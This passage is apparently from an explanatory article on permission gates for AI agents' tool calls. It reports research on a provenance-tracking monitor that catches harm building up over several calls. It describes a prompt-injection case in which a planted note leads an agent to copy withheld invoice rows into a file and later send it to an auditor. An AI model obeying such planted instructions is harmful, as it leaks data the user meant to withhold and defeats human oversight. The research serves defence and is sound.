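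If every destructive tool required an answer through the server, 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts would be refusals of calls the user had already approved. To avoid these refusals, Yao and colleagues propose that the protocol let a host declare that it obtains human approval. A server could then refuse a call only when nobody had been asked to approve it. The server would have to trust that declaration, just as hosts now have to trust servers' labels.

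### Permitted calls with a forbidden result

Even a gate that judges each call correctly can miss harm that builds up over several calls. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file named `report.csv`. Several steps later, the agent asks to send that file to the auditor.

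The final call uses a permitted tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary. Nothing in the call shows that the file contains the rows the user wanted to withhold. The host can detect the problem only if it has recorded how the agent made the file.

The researchers built a monitor that records each tool call and its effects without relying on the agent's account. When the agent creates a file, the monitor links the file to everything that went into it. Before a later call, the monitor compares the combined effect with the user's original restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". The gate blocks the call if the result is "violation" or "unknown".

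They tested the gate with two small open-weight models. It reduced the number of attacked runs in which agents carried out forbidden actions from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. The number of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 104 to 100 out of 120 and from 110 to 106. Each check took a median of 24 milliseconds and needed no additional model call.

Much of this protection depends on the history of earlier steps. With the full record, the monitor detected 86% of violations that built up over several calls. Without the links between files and their origins, it detected 60%, and without any memory of earlier steps, 20%. With only part of the record, detection fell to 64%, and completion of legitimate tasks dropped to 76.7% because the gate blocked every case it could not assess. A host connected to servers it can't observe would often have only a partial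 record.

The researchers also used the record to help people decide. Volunteers approved 32.5% of forbidden actions when they saw the user's original restriction and a full log of events. They approved 24.2% when the display combined the relevant events into one statement of the consequence, though the difference could be due to chance. Both displays took more than twice as long to read as a conventional prompt, and people using them approved somewhat fewer legitimate actions. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 forbidden actions with either display.
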